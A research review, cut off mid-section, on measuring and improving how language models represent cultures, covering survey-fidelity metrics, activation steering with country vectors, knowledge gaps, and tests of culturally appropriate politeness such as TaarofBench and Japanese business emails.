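Most survey studies compare a model's answers with a country's average answers. This can miss a lot, as the invented example below shows. In it, people in one country rate the statement "Adult children should live with their parents until they marry" from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

| Who answers | 50 older people | 50 younger people | National average | National spread correct? |
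|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 40 answer 5, 10 answer 3 | 40 answer 1, 10 answer 3 | 3.0 | |
| Model A | All answer 3 | All answer 3 | 3.0 | No |
| Model B | 20 answer 5, 10 answer 3, 20 answer 1 | 20 answer 5, 10 answer 3, 20 answer 1 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Model C | 40 answer 1, 10 answer 3 | 40 answer 5, 10 answer 3 | 3.0 | Yes |

All three models match the national average perfectly. Model A gives everyone an opinion that only a fifth of the country holds. Model B reproduces the national disagreement but not the split between generations, and Model C gives each generation the other's view. Comparing the full national distribution of answers reveals only Model A's error. To find the other two, researchers have to compare the answers within each generation.

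da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, do this with three scores. They measure the distance between two sets of answers by how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other, as a fraction of the maximum.

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each group's real answers and the model's answers for that group.
- Adaptability compares the typical distance between groups in the model with that in the survey. It is 1 if they are equal and falls if the model's groups are too similar or too different.
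- Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, and so measures whether the same groups resemble one another in both.

In the example, Models A and B both have an accuracy of 0.6 and an adaptability of 0. Model C has an accuracy of 0.2 but a perfect adaptability of 1, because swapping the two groups leaves the distance between them unchanged. For the same reason, a model that reversed every group's answers would get a perfect score for structure, so the scores are useful only together.

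The study applied the scores to four World Values Survey questions, with up to 687 groups defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of obtaining answers, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure score was 0.06. However, giving every group the same overall distribution, with no demographic information, was at least as accurate in 157 of the 164 combinations.

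Some of the weak structure may come from the survey, since dividing respondents into many groups makes the results for small groups noisy. Comparing two random halves of the respondents would show how high a score is possible, but this noise can't explain why the models were rarely more accurate than a single distribution used for everyone. CultureLLM-style fine-tuning on survey averages didn't improve the overall score, even where it brought a model closer to Mexico's average.

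Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, measures how far a group shares one set of answers. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) compares it to working out the answer key of a test and marking the test-takers at the same time. The method correlates each respondent's answers with everyone else's and extracts the main pattern of agreement. It then computes the consensus answers, giving more weight to respondents who follow that pattern closely. The strength of the consensus is λ₁ / Σλ, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues.

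*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied it to 12 World Values Survey topics in five countries with high ethnic diversity and five with low. The study compared each country's human respondents with 60 simulated ones, made by giving ten models six prompts each. A positive difference in the table means that the simulated respondents agreed with one another more than the human respondents did.

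| Topic | Country group | Consensus answers that matched | Strength of consensus, models minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | High diversity | 80% | +0.23 |
| Corruption | Low diversity | 88% | +0.12 |
| Science and technology | High diversity | 36% | +0.20 |
| Science and technology | Low diversity | 48% | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | High diversity | 44% | −0.03 |
| Happiness and well-being | Low diversity | 36% | −0.31 |

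The models chose the majority view on corruption but overstated how many people share it. Their answers on science and technology agreed with one another but mostly differed from people's. In the less diverse countries, people largely agreed about happiness, but the models did not. These patterns come from a mixed panel of models, half of them from the Qwen family, so they don't show how well any one model represents a country.

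One model can also produce a strong consensus by repeating itself under different personas. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio λ₁/λ₂ above 3 indicates a single shared culture. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports a median ratio of 23 for panels of four personas, all played by Qwen2.5-7B, in 20 countries. Pairs of personas chose the same side about 95% of the time. The ratio can therefore identify an incoherent panel but not an overly uniform one.

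*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different target, an equal share of choices for each of 12 cultures. Its 304 everyday questions, adapted from BLEnD, each have four reasonable answers from four different cultures. With no context, British and American answers together made up about 35% of six models' choices, compared with 17% under equal shares. Rotating the options ruled out a simple preference for one position. When the prompt gave the user's location and asked for something locally appropriate, the models picked the right culture's answer 50–66% of the time.

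The paper concludes that prompting widens the gap between favoured and neglected cultures, but it seems to compare figures on different scales. The gap before prompting is a difference between shares that add up to 1 across 12 cultures. The gap afterwards is too large for that scale and is consistent with a difference between success rates. When both are converted to how often a model picks a culture's answer when it is available, the gap is about 30 percentage points before prompting and 15–19 afterwards, so prompting probably narrowed it.

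Equal shares are a sensible test of whether a model favours some cultures over others, but they don't describe any population. A model could pass the test by giving the same stereotyped Ethiopian answer every time.

### What better measurement can repair

Defenders of survey tests can reply that no other source has answers from real people in as many countries. DiSCo does not compare models with human data, and Re³Culture covers only four countries. Without surveys, researchers would have no broad check on whether a model's portrayal of Jordanians, for example, resembles real Jordanians at all.

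They can also reduce much of the noise. If a researcher uses n wordings and repeats each one r times, the random error in the average has variance

σ_w² / n + σ_s² / (n · r)

where σ_w² is the variance between wordings and σ_s² the variance between repetitions. Suppose both are 1. Thirty repetitions of one wording give 1.03, while thirty wordings used once each give 0.07. Repetition alone therefore achieves little, as the JEV results also suggest. Reversing the options in half the prompts cancels a preference for the first or last one. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, recommends letting models reason first, drawing dozens of samples and using several measures, because two common ones agreed only weakly.

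Didenko and colleagues found evidence that differences between models remain fairly stable. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios with two legitimate choices, such as a traditional and a secular one. Changing the model's role, the topic, the language or the randomness setting shifted scores by over 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. The options always appeared in the same order, which weakens this evidence. The answer that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify, so a model that tended to pick the second option would have ranked high throughout. The test also has no human baseline, so it can rank models but can't show which country they resemble.

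The Western lean is the best-supported finding on default behaviour. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including those from China, fell in its self-expression half. In JEV, answers given without a persona were closer to the American personas' answers than to the Saudi personas' in 15 of 16 combinations of set-up and language. DiSCo found a similar lean without using values questions.

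Large effects of naming a country also seem too big to be explained by wording alone. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, which averaged over ten wordings, naming Jordan reduced GPT-4o's distance from that country by 3.7 units, and no change of tone moved any model that far. JEV supports the same conclusion, but only for the direction of change and for one pair of countries.

Precise positions and small differences in survey scores are unreliable. Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o about 0.45 units from the reference position they took from Tao and colleagues, more than twice the 0.20 units between GPT-4o and Finland. "Closest to Finland" is therefore safer to read as "somewhere near northern Europe", and if a prompt improves a score by a few tenths of a unit, the wording of the test may be the reason.

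## Steering the model's internal activations

When a model's answers don't reflect a stated culture, the model may never have learned the relevant facts, or it may have learned them and failed to use them, a problem called poor elicitation. Missing facts call for new training data, while poor elicitation may need only a better prompt or a small change inside the model. Activation steering can help tell the two apart. If applying the same small change to every question improves the answers, the model had probably already learned the facts, because one small change can hardly contain all the answers.

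### Answers with and without a stated country

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky and colleagues tested seven models for the same pattern, using questions with one American option and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. They compared English questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" with questions in the local language that named no country. The share of local answers was usually more than 10 points higher when the question named the country, and as much as 68 points higher for Aya-8B in Bengali. The gap was smaller in larger models, at 22 points for Gemma-2-27B and 35 for Gemma-2-9B.

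Weak language skills could explain part of the gap, since only one side of the comparison is in English. They can't explain all of it, because putting one local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", before the question greatly reduced it.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Naming the country raised Gemma-2-9B's share of local answers from 43% to 100% when the question was which city the user probably lives in, but only from 75% to 86% on CulturalBench. The largest gaps are on questions where missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since nearly every model has learned, for example, that Istanbul is in Turkey.

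### One vector per country

To steer Gemma-2-9B, Veselovsky and colleagues ran the same questions with and without the sentence about where the user lives. They averaged the model's internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, over each set and took the difference:

v = (average state with the country) − (average state without it)

As the model generates text, the software replaces the activation h at one layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength.

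With only two options, such a vector might simply steer the model away from the American one, so the researchers repeated the test with five options from five countries, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also built a "universal" vector for each country by averaging the vectors of the other countries. The table gives the share of correct local answers.

| Country | No country named | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country named in the prompt |
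|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42% | 54% | 72% | 86% |
| France | 23% | 29% | 31% | 86% |
| Russia | 29% | 57% | 54% | 91% |
| Turkey | 29% | 44% | 53% | 84% |
| United States | 22% | 37% | 60% | 85% |

The universal vector is the best evidence here that the problem is poor elicitation rather than missing knowledge. The vector used for Turkey was built entirely from other countries' data, so it can't have supplied facts about Turkey, yet it raised the share of Turkish answers by 15 percentage points. It seems to make the model answer for the place the language suggests. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report results from the best layer and strength for each country.

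The French result shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge even when steering fails to elicit it. Steering barely helped, but naming France in the prompt produced 86% correct answers.

Steering did have an advantage in open-ended writing. Naming the country made 30 replies to the same prompt more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.33 to 0.37, while steering raised it only to 0.34. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also rated the steered texts less stereotyped than the prompted ones in four of five languages. But the vectors were imprecise. In four of the ten short samples printed in the paper, the model attributed the dance or dish to somewhere other than the target country. For example, it described a Levantine dance and a Syrian dip when steered towards Turkey, and a dance from Tamil Nadu in India when steered towards Bangladesh.

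Vectors built from language alone have much less effect. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* computed them from translations of the same sentences, which differ in language but hardly in cultural content. Spanish-speaking countries therefore had to share one vector. The largest accuracy gain for any language-region pair was 1.5 points, and accuracy fell for others.

### Cultural embeddings

Khanuja and colleagues built their vectors from statements about cultures, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature tends to become active for one recognisable topic, such as olive oil, whereas a single number in the original state may respond to many unrelated things. The method has five steps:

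1. Collect statements about 22 countries. For each country, the researchers took 100 from CANDLE, a collection of cultural statements from the web, and had GPT-4.1 write 100 less obvious ones. After a check by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4,334 remained.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the highest activation of every feature.
3. Select the features that reveal most about the country. The measure is mutual information, I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))], where a is a feature's activation and c the country. It is zero if the feature is equally active for every country.
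4. Average the selected features over each country's statements. The result is the country's prototype, or cultural embedding.
5. Subtract the average prototype of the other countries from that of the target country. The autoencoder converts this difference into a vector v in the model's own state, and the software applies h′ = h + αv.

The paper illustrates the method with an invented example of three countries and four features. A breakfast feature is equally active for all three countries, so step 3 removes it. The last two rows below continue the example through step 5.

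| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Average of the other two countries | 0 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Steering direction for Japan | +4.67 | −2.17 | −0.83 |

Tea is common in Japan, but steering towards Japan makes it less likely here because the British statements mention it more. The vector emphasises what sets a country apart over what is typical of it. This can bring out unusual details, but it can also produce caricature.

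A small strength α hardly changes the text. Increasing it adds cultural content but eventually makes the writing less fluent. For each country, the researchers tried values from 0.25 to 2. They chose the smallest value that kept fluency at 5 out of 10 or above and made the steered text score higher for cultural faithfulness than text from a prompt naming the country. This was 0.5 for 13 countries, 0.25 for eight and 1 for Russia.

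### What the embeddings revealed and changed

Before steering, the researchers tested whether Gemma-2-9B's internal state contains information about countries. They removed country names from the statements and trained a simple classifier to identify the country from the state. It reached a macro-F1 score (the average F1 over all countries) of 53.2, compared with 4.5 for guessing. A perfect score was impossible because many statements fit several countries and the labels include the United Kingdom, England and Scotland separately. The result shows that the model can recognise a custom described in text, which is easier than recalling it unprompted.

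The prototypes also served to measure the model's default behaviour. When the prompt named no country, about 60% of replies were closest to the prototypes for the United States or the United Kingdom. Naming a country cut that share to 35%, and steering spread the replies more evenly still. The steering result is partly circular, because the same features are used both to steer the model and to measure its replies.

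The main test used creative prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story. Two model judges compared steered text from a prompt that didn't mention a country with unsteered text from a prompt that began "I am from [country]."

| Gemma-2-9B, compared with naming the country | Steering won | Steering lost |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, steering alone | 48% | 24% |
| Rarity of the cultural details, steering alone | 53% | 17% |

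The remaining comparisons were ties, including every case where the judges disagreed. Steering combined with naming the country beat naming the country alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

These results are promising, but the test favours steering in several ways. "I am from Thailand" is a weak instruction because it includes no request for Thai content, and many of the prompts, such as one to explain photosynthesis to a five-year-old, give no reason to add any. The judges scored how faithfully a text represents Thai culture, so a plain explanation of photosynthesis would score lower than one full of Thai references, even if the user would prefer the plain one. A prompt requesting little-known local details would have been a fairer comparison. The choice of α also relied on scores against the "I am from Thailand" baseline.

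No one from the 22 countries rated the texts. This matters most for rarity, because the judges had no reference answers and an invented custom can look like a rare one. About half of the source statements came from GPT-4.1, so the prototypes partly reflect another model's picture of each country. That picture also depends on what people write about a country. Russia's most distinctive features, for example, concern sanctions and geopolitics, while those of France and Italy concern food. The models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters. The method also needs a trained autoencoder and access to a model's internal state, so ordinary users of commercial chatbots can't use it.

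The benefit of steering varied greatly by country. In 25 faithfulness comparisons per country, steering alone won 19 and lost 3 for Thailand, and won 15 and lost 5 for India. But it won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt, and won 5 and lost 10 for Israel. When the prompt also named the country, steering helped for both Egypt (13 wins, 5 losses) and Israel (9 wins, 6 losses). Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the Egypt and Israel vectors contain relevant content but don't identify the country clearly enough on their own. Steering towards Japan also made the text more similar to the prototypes of South Korea and China. The researchers see this as a sign that the model groups related cultures sensibly, but it could equally be the imprecision that produced a Syrian dip for Turkey.

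### Steering values and explanations

Values are harder to steer separately. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters along the two axes of the World Values Survey's map. They measured the models' values with dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. Combining steering with a prompt brought the models' values closer on average to those of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam than either method did alone.

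However, steering the models along one axis also moved them 72–81% as far along the other. Countries' own positions on the two axes correlate at 0.47, so the models may have learned a real association. Still, this link makes some targets hard to reach, such as a country that is secular but puts survival before self-expression. The prompt alone lowered Gemma's accuracy on Global MMLU from 60.8% to 56.2%, and the combined method lowered it to 53.0%.

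The same technique can target an audience defined by its expertise. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, steered explanations towards 11 groups, including biologists, philosophers and game developers. They took answers from the matching forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and had a model describe the writers' style and knowledge in sentences such as "The author includes code snippets". For each of the most characteristic sentences, they subtracted the steered model's internal state for the negated version from its state for the original. They then added a weighted sum of these differences to the model's internal state as it wrote.

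The researchers measured how well a classifier could recognise the intended group (specificity) and the share of claims that Wikipedia supported (factuality). For Qwen2.5-7B, with the group and its attributes already in the prompt, steering raised specificity from 0.22 to 0.44 and lowered factuality from 0.30 to 0.23. With the same prompt, an older method that builds the vector from whole forum answers raised specificity to 0.80 but lowered factuality to 0.10.

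Nine experts then rated explanations written for their own group from 1 to 5.

| Method | Tailored to the group | Plausible | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the group | 3.12 | 4.56 | 4.03 |
| Older steering method, with the same prompt | 3.46 | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| New method, with attributes also in the prompt | 4.17 | 3.87 | 3.64 |

Better tailoring didn't make the explanations more helpful. When asked how DNA works, the model that was steered towards game developers compared DNA to a game's code, then gave advice on writing code and never explained the molecule. We can't tell from the ratings how much the vector contributed, because the new method also had a more detailed prompt than the other two. Agreement between the experts was also low. Even so, the ratings cast doubt on whether a high score for cultural faithfulness, like those in Khanuja and colleagues' test, means that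 a text serves readers better.

### Missing knowledge or poor elicitation

Steering results come mostly from well-documented countries. Khanuja and colleagues included only countries with at least 500 statements in CANDLE, and none of the 22 is in sub-Saharan Africa. Evidence about less-documented countries has to come from broader tests of knowledge.

The largest is a set of more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, mostly from local exams, each in its original language and in English. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models together do no better than guessing in either language. This was true of 13.6% of questions about regional facts, and among countries with many questions, the share was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. The best models may still know the answers to some of these questions. Nineteen of the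 23 models were open-weight, many of them small, and if only the four frontier models answered a question correctly, the success rate would be 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A faulty answer key would also make a question appear knowledge-dark.

The same test contains evidence of poor elicitation. On regional facts, all four frontier models did better in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, while most of the open-weight models did better in English. Some of the frontier models' gap may come from errors in the machine translations, but it suggests that the language of the question affects which facts a model can retrieve.

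Models also lack some knowledge about richer countries. *Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026) found that models consistently failed questions based on facts that appear in the Cantonese or Bavarian Wikipedia but not in the Mandarin or German one. Web search doesn't reliably supply such facts. In *MSQA* (2026), a test of local knowledge in many languages, search results raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite by only 4 to 5 points and didn't help DeepSeek-V3.2. The search may have missed poorly indexed local pages, or the models may have failed to use what it found.

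A model can also leave out facts that it confirms when asked. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) examines nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border. In one case, a model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, then denied any cross-border connection in an open-ended answer. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but their open-ended answers on those topics represented cross-border ties hardly better than the rest (8.50 and 8.35 out of 12). This favours poor elicitation as the explanation, but the yes-or-no questions concerned documented ties, so a model biased towards yes could answer them correctly without having the knowledge. On the Igbo questions, models were also much better at picking the right answer than at explaining a custom.

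Training can make knowledge harder to reach. Post-training data contain far less cultural material than web text, which may be one reason models don't use what they learned in pretraining. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, studied training that makes a model process different languages more alike, so that facts learned in one are available in another. One such method raised exam scores by 1.9 points but lowered accuracy on local questions by 3.4. Steering the model at different layers for universal and local facts then improved both scores, which suggests that the training had hidden some local knowledge without erasing it. The steering didn't remove the trade-off completely.

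Poor elicitation is therefore the better explanation for failures on common facts about well-documented countries. This explanation fits Turkey, Russia and France, where naming the country was enough to get mostly correct answers, and probably Thailand and India, where the evidence depends on model judges. It also fits Bangladesh, at least for everyday facts, and probably Egypt and Israel, where steering worked once the prompt named the country. Missing knowledge more likely explains many failures on Ghana and Nigeria, and on local facts that people record mainly in a regional language, even in a country as well documented as Germany. A developer can check a particular case by naming the country and asking an open question in both English and the local language. If the model fails both times, a steering vector is unlikely to help, and the developer will need sources or training data that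 contain the answer.

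## Whether tone fits the culture named

A model that has learned about a culture may not apply that knowledge to its style. It could answer a questionnaire as most Japanese people would, accepting large differences in rank, and then draft a blunt email to a Japanese boss. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, point out that matching a country's values is a different skill from following its conventions of speech. Tone therefore needs its own tests, which mostly look at three features of language:

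- directness: how openly a speaker states a wish. "I'm asking you to clean the kitchen" is direct, while "You've been busy here, haven't you?" only hints at it.
- mitigation: wording that softens a demand, such as "I was wondering if you could …", a reason, or an apology before the request
- honorifics: forms that mark respect or rank. Japanese speakers add *-san* or *-sama* to a name, for example, and choose verb forms to suit the listener.

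These can vary independently. "I'm asking for two more days, and I'm terribly sorry for the trouble" is direct but heavily mitigated.

A good test item separates tone from meaning. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) introduces a Japanese test in which the model might, for example, complete a junior employee's sentence to a client's senior manager. The four wrong options mean the same as the right one but have the wrong register, so the model can't pick the answer by meaning alone.

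### Persian ritual politeness

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenes that test whether language models can follow taarof. Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in which people decline offers before accepting them, argue over who pays and play down compliments. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, for example, the driver may say "Be my guest this time", and a passenger who knows the custom insists on paying.

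The researchers identified 30 types of taarof in academic and cultural sources and wrote 150 scenes. GPT-4 produced two variants of each, and five native Persian speakers reviewed them all. In one scene, set in an Iranian office, the model plays an employee whose boss gets up to pour coffee and offers a cup. The employee should decline at first. In 30% of the scenes, taarof would be out of place. For example, a CEO could seem disrespectful by declining a traditional tea that an employee had brought for everyone. The prompt never mentions taarof, so the model must infer from the situation whether it applies. GPT-4 then judged each reply against a written description of the expected behaviour. On a sample of 50 replies, its judgments matched human labels 94% of the time.

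The study tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on Persian text. Three groups of 11 people also responded to 30 of the scenes. Heritage speakers typically learned Persian at home while growing up in another country.

| Who responded | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
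| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models' high scores in the last column are weak evidence of cultural understanding, because a model that accepted every offer and thanked everyone for every compliment would do well on those scenes without using any knowledge of Iran. The low scores in the other column suggest that the models were mostly doing this.

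Deleting "in Iran" from the prompt hardly changed the scores of the three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, so their correct replies probably came from general politeness rather than the stated country. All five models did best on gifts, where several other cultures also expect an initial refusal, and worst on requests and compliments. The two smaller models made some use of the country, since Llama 3 lost 11.7 points without it and Dorna lost 4.5.

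Writing the prompts in Persian had a much larger effect. It raised scores on the scenes that called for taarof by 11 points for Dorna, 13 for Llama 3, 25 for Claude, 32 for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-4o. The larger models had evidently learned much of the custom, but an English prompt that mentioned Iran didn't bring it out. On survey values, however, the named country mattered more than the language. One plausible reason for the difference is that Persian text is full of people using taarof, while English text about Iran more often describes attitudes and beliefs. Persian training alone didn't have the same effect as a Persian prompt, since Dorna scored 40.7% in English and the Llama model it came from scored 41.7%.

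Some correct replies also relied on gender stereotypes. In 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in gender, GPT-4o followed the norm 43.6% of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man. Claude's figures were 46.4% and 32.7%. These gaps could partly reflect real behaviour, since Iranians may use more taarof with women. But when a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying and gave the stereotyped reason that men customarily do, although the norm in that scene applies to everyone.

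*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that TaarofBench covers only one specific kind of interaction, while most developers want to assess a much wider range of cultural knowledge. The objection is fair if the score is used to measure how well a model fits Iranian culture. TaarofBench also tests more than tone, because taarof governs what people do (accept or decline) as well as how they phrase it. A model could decline an offer of coffee far too casually and still pass.

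### Politeness scores and model judges

A general politeness score would have missed most of these failures. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an open-source classifier from Intel, which rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite. Only 41.7% of the same replies fitted the norm, so at least 42.8% were polite and still wrong. In a typical case, a co-worker offers to share some lunch, and the model thanks them warmly and says it would love to try some. The wording is polite, but the model should have declined first. Training a model to raise its politeness score could make it friendlier without making it more suitable for Iranian users.

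Language models used as judges have trouble with finer distinctions. *LoCar* (2026), a test for in-car assistants, found that they often confused two neighbouring levels of Korean politeness, the everyday *haeyo* style and the more formal *hapsyo* style. Korean marks the level in the verb ending, so the researchers added a program that checks the endings, and agreement with human raters rose from 0.69 to 0.94. This method works only where grammar marks respect, and it can't determine whether a choice such as refusing lunch was appropriate.

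To judge whether a reply's tone fits a culture, researchers need people who know the local customs. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) recruited native speakers of 47 language varieties to rate replies on several qualities, including "localized tone", meaning local expressions and sensitivity to the culture. A prompt might ask how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering. The raters agreed closely on localized tone, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, so their judgements reflect more than individual taste.

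Model judges without special training did much worse. When comparing two replies, the best of eight matched the human verdict (one reply better, the other better, or a tie) for only 59% of pairs across all the qualities. Fine-tuning brought one judge up to about human level. But when the researchers used a trained judge to improve another model, model judges scored the improvement 0.6 points higher than human raters did. Small gains in tone are therefore doubtful when only a model has scored them.

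### Teaching a model taarof

Sadr and colleagues also tried to improve Llama 3 8B. Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt raised its score from 37.2% to 57.6% on test scenes that called for taarof. They then fine-tuned it on 345 scenes and kept 105 for testing, with all variants of a scene in the same set. The training data were 532 labelled replies, some from the five tested models and some that GPT-4 wrote as good and bad examples.

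| Llama 3 8B, test scenes | Taarof expected (78 scenes) | Taarof out of place (27 scenes) | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Accuracy where taarof was out of place rose by only four scenes with supervised fine-tuning and two with DPO, too few to establish an improvement or rule out a small loss. On the training scenes, DPO's accuracy in such cases fell from 86.6% to 85.7%. The results do rule out the worst outcome, a model that has learned to refuse everything. But all the scenes took place in Iran, so they don't show whether the trained model would wrongly apply taarof in other countries.

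Supervised fine-tuning seems to have caused a lot of memorisation. Where taarof was expected, the model got 93.5% of its training scenes right but only 59.0% of the new ones. The DPO model, unusually, did better on new scenes (79.5%) than on those it had trained on (68.4%). The test scenes may have happened to suit it, and if so, the gain would be smaller on a larger set. GPT-4 also helped write the training replies and then judged the results, so the models may partly have learned what GPT-4 accepts. In one scene that counted as a success, a friend offers to buy the popcorn and the DPO model insists on paying because "You're a guest in our home", although they are at a cinema.

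Still, an improvement of 42 points is too large to explain this way, and DPO came close to the native speakers' 81.8%. Most of the remaining failures involved saying things that a polite Iranian would leave unsaid. For example, a grandson asked about a holiday destination should let his grandfather decide first, but the trained model suggested the Caspian Sea.

### English emails for a Japanese boss

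TaarofBench scores each reply as right or wrong, whereas Tenzer and colleagues examined which features of tone change when a prompt describes the reader. Native English speakers at a large American technology company wrote five fictional emails to a supervisor: a request for a deadline extension, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. The February 2025 version of GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three prompts. The first asked only for a translation. The second said that a US subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite, respectful tone. The third added rules of Japanese business etiquette, such as using job titles and avoiding direct refusals.

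A specialist in cross-cultural communication trained a native Japanese speaker to label the relevant features in every email. The table gives totals for the five emails.

| Feature | English originals | Translate only | Recipient described | Norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Requests and statements framed around "I" | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
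| Intensifiers, as in "terribly sorry" | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Attempts to secure agreement in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The plain translations kept the first names and only added *-san* or *-sama*. When the prompt described the recipient, the translations used surnames and stronger apologies and thanks, and dropped phrases that thank the boss in advance for agreeing, which can sound presumptuous. Stating the norms added job titles, the sender's full name (which is why first names reappear) and more self-deprecation. The word "I" almost disappeared with every prompt, but Japanese normally omits pronouns, so this is weak evidence of cultural adaptation.

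The model adjusted forms of address and some kinds of mitigation, but the directness of its requests hardly changed with any of the prompts, even when the prompt said that Japanese communication is often indirect. Tenzer and colleagues describe a stepwise shift in four of their six categories, but their counts suggest that most of the change came from describing the recipient and that the etiquette rules added a few features.

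One of those additions changed the message. In the original request for more time, the sender explained that a dashboard run by a colleague was out of date. The translation made with the etiquette rules added the phrase "my failure to check properly". This may read as ordinary courtesy in Japanese, but the sender hadn't admitted to any such failure.

Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7, without seeing the English.

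| Average rating | Translate only | Recipient described | Norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness of tone | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to comply | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

Readers rated the translations from both longer prompts as slightly more appropriate than those from the plain prompt, but the difference between the two longer prompts could be due to chance. For willingness to comply, only the difference between the plain prompt and the full etiquette rules was statistically significant. The plain translations already scored well, which left limited room for improvement. The appropriateness score averages ratings of politeness, directness and formality, so it can't show which changes readers noticed.

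Tenzer and colleagues advise users that one line of cultural context is enough for a noticeable improvement. Their experiment doesn't quite test that, because the prompt that described the recipient also gave the model the role of an experienced translator with a strong background in Japanese etiquette and included an explicit request for politeness. A fairer test of a stated audience would add only the words "The reader is my Japanese supervisor".

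### Language as an unstated cue

The language of a request can also be an implicit cue to tone. The largest study of this effect is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) gives the sampling period as two weeks in May 2026.

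The researchers had Claude check which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its replies expressed in each conversation. They then used a statistical method to group values that tend to occur together into four scales. Claude's replies differed most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with polite phrasing, humour and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Claude was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users themselves expressed.

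This is good evidence that 2026 models change their manner with the language, but the size of the effect is hard to judge. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Claude also did the labelling, and it may have counted some courtesies as warmth that an Arabic speaker would find routine. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the variation users want or what causes it, though it suspects the amount and type of training data in each language. The researchers give the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

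A developer might try to get the same effect in English by giving the model a persona. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested this on eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum. For each of 12 other languages, they compared two ways of answering. In one, the model read and answered the question in that language, and the researchers analysed an English translation of the answer. In the other, the model answered in English as a "native speaker" of that language.

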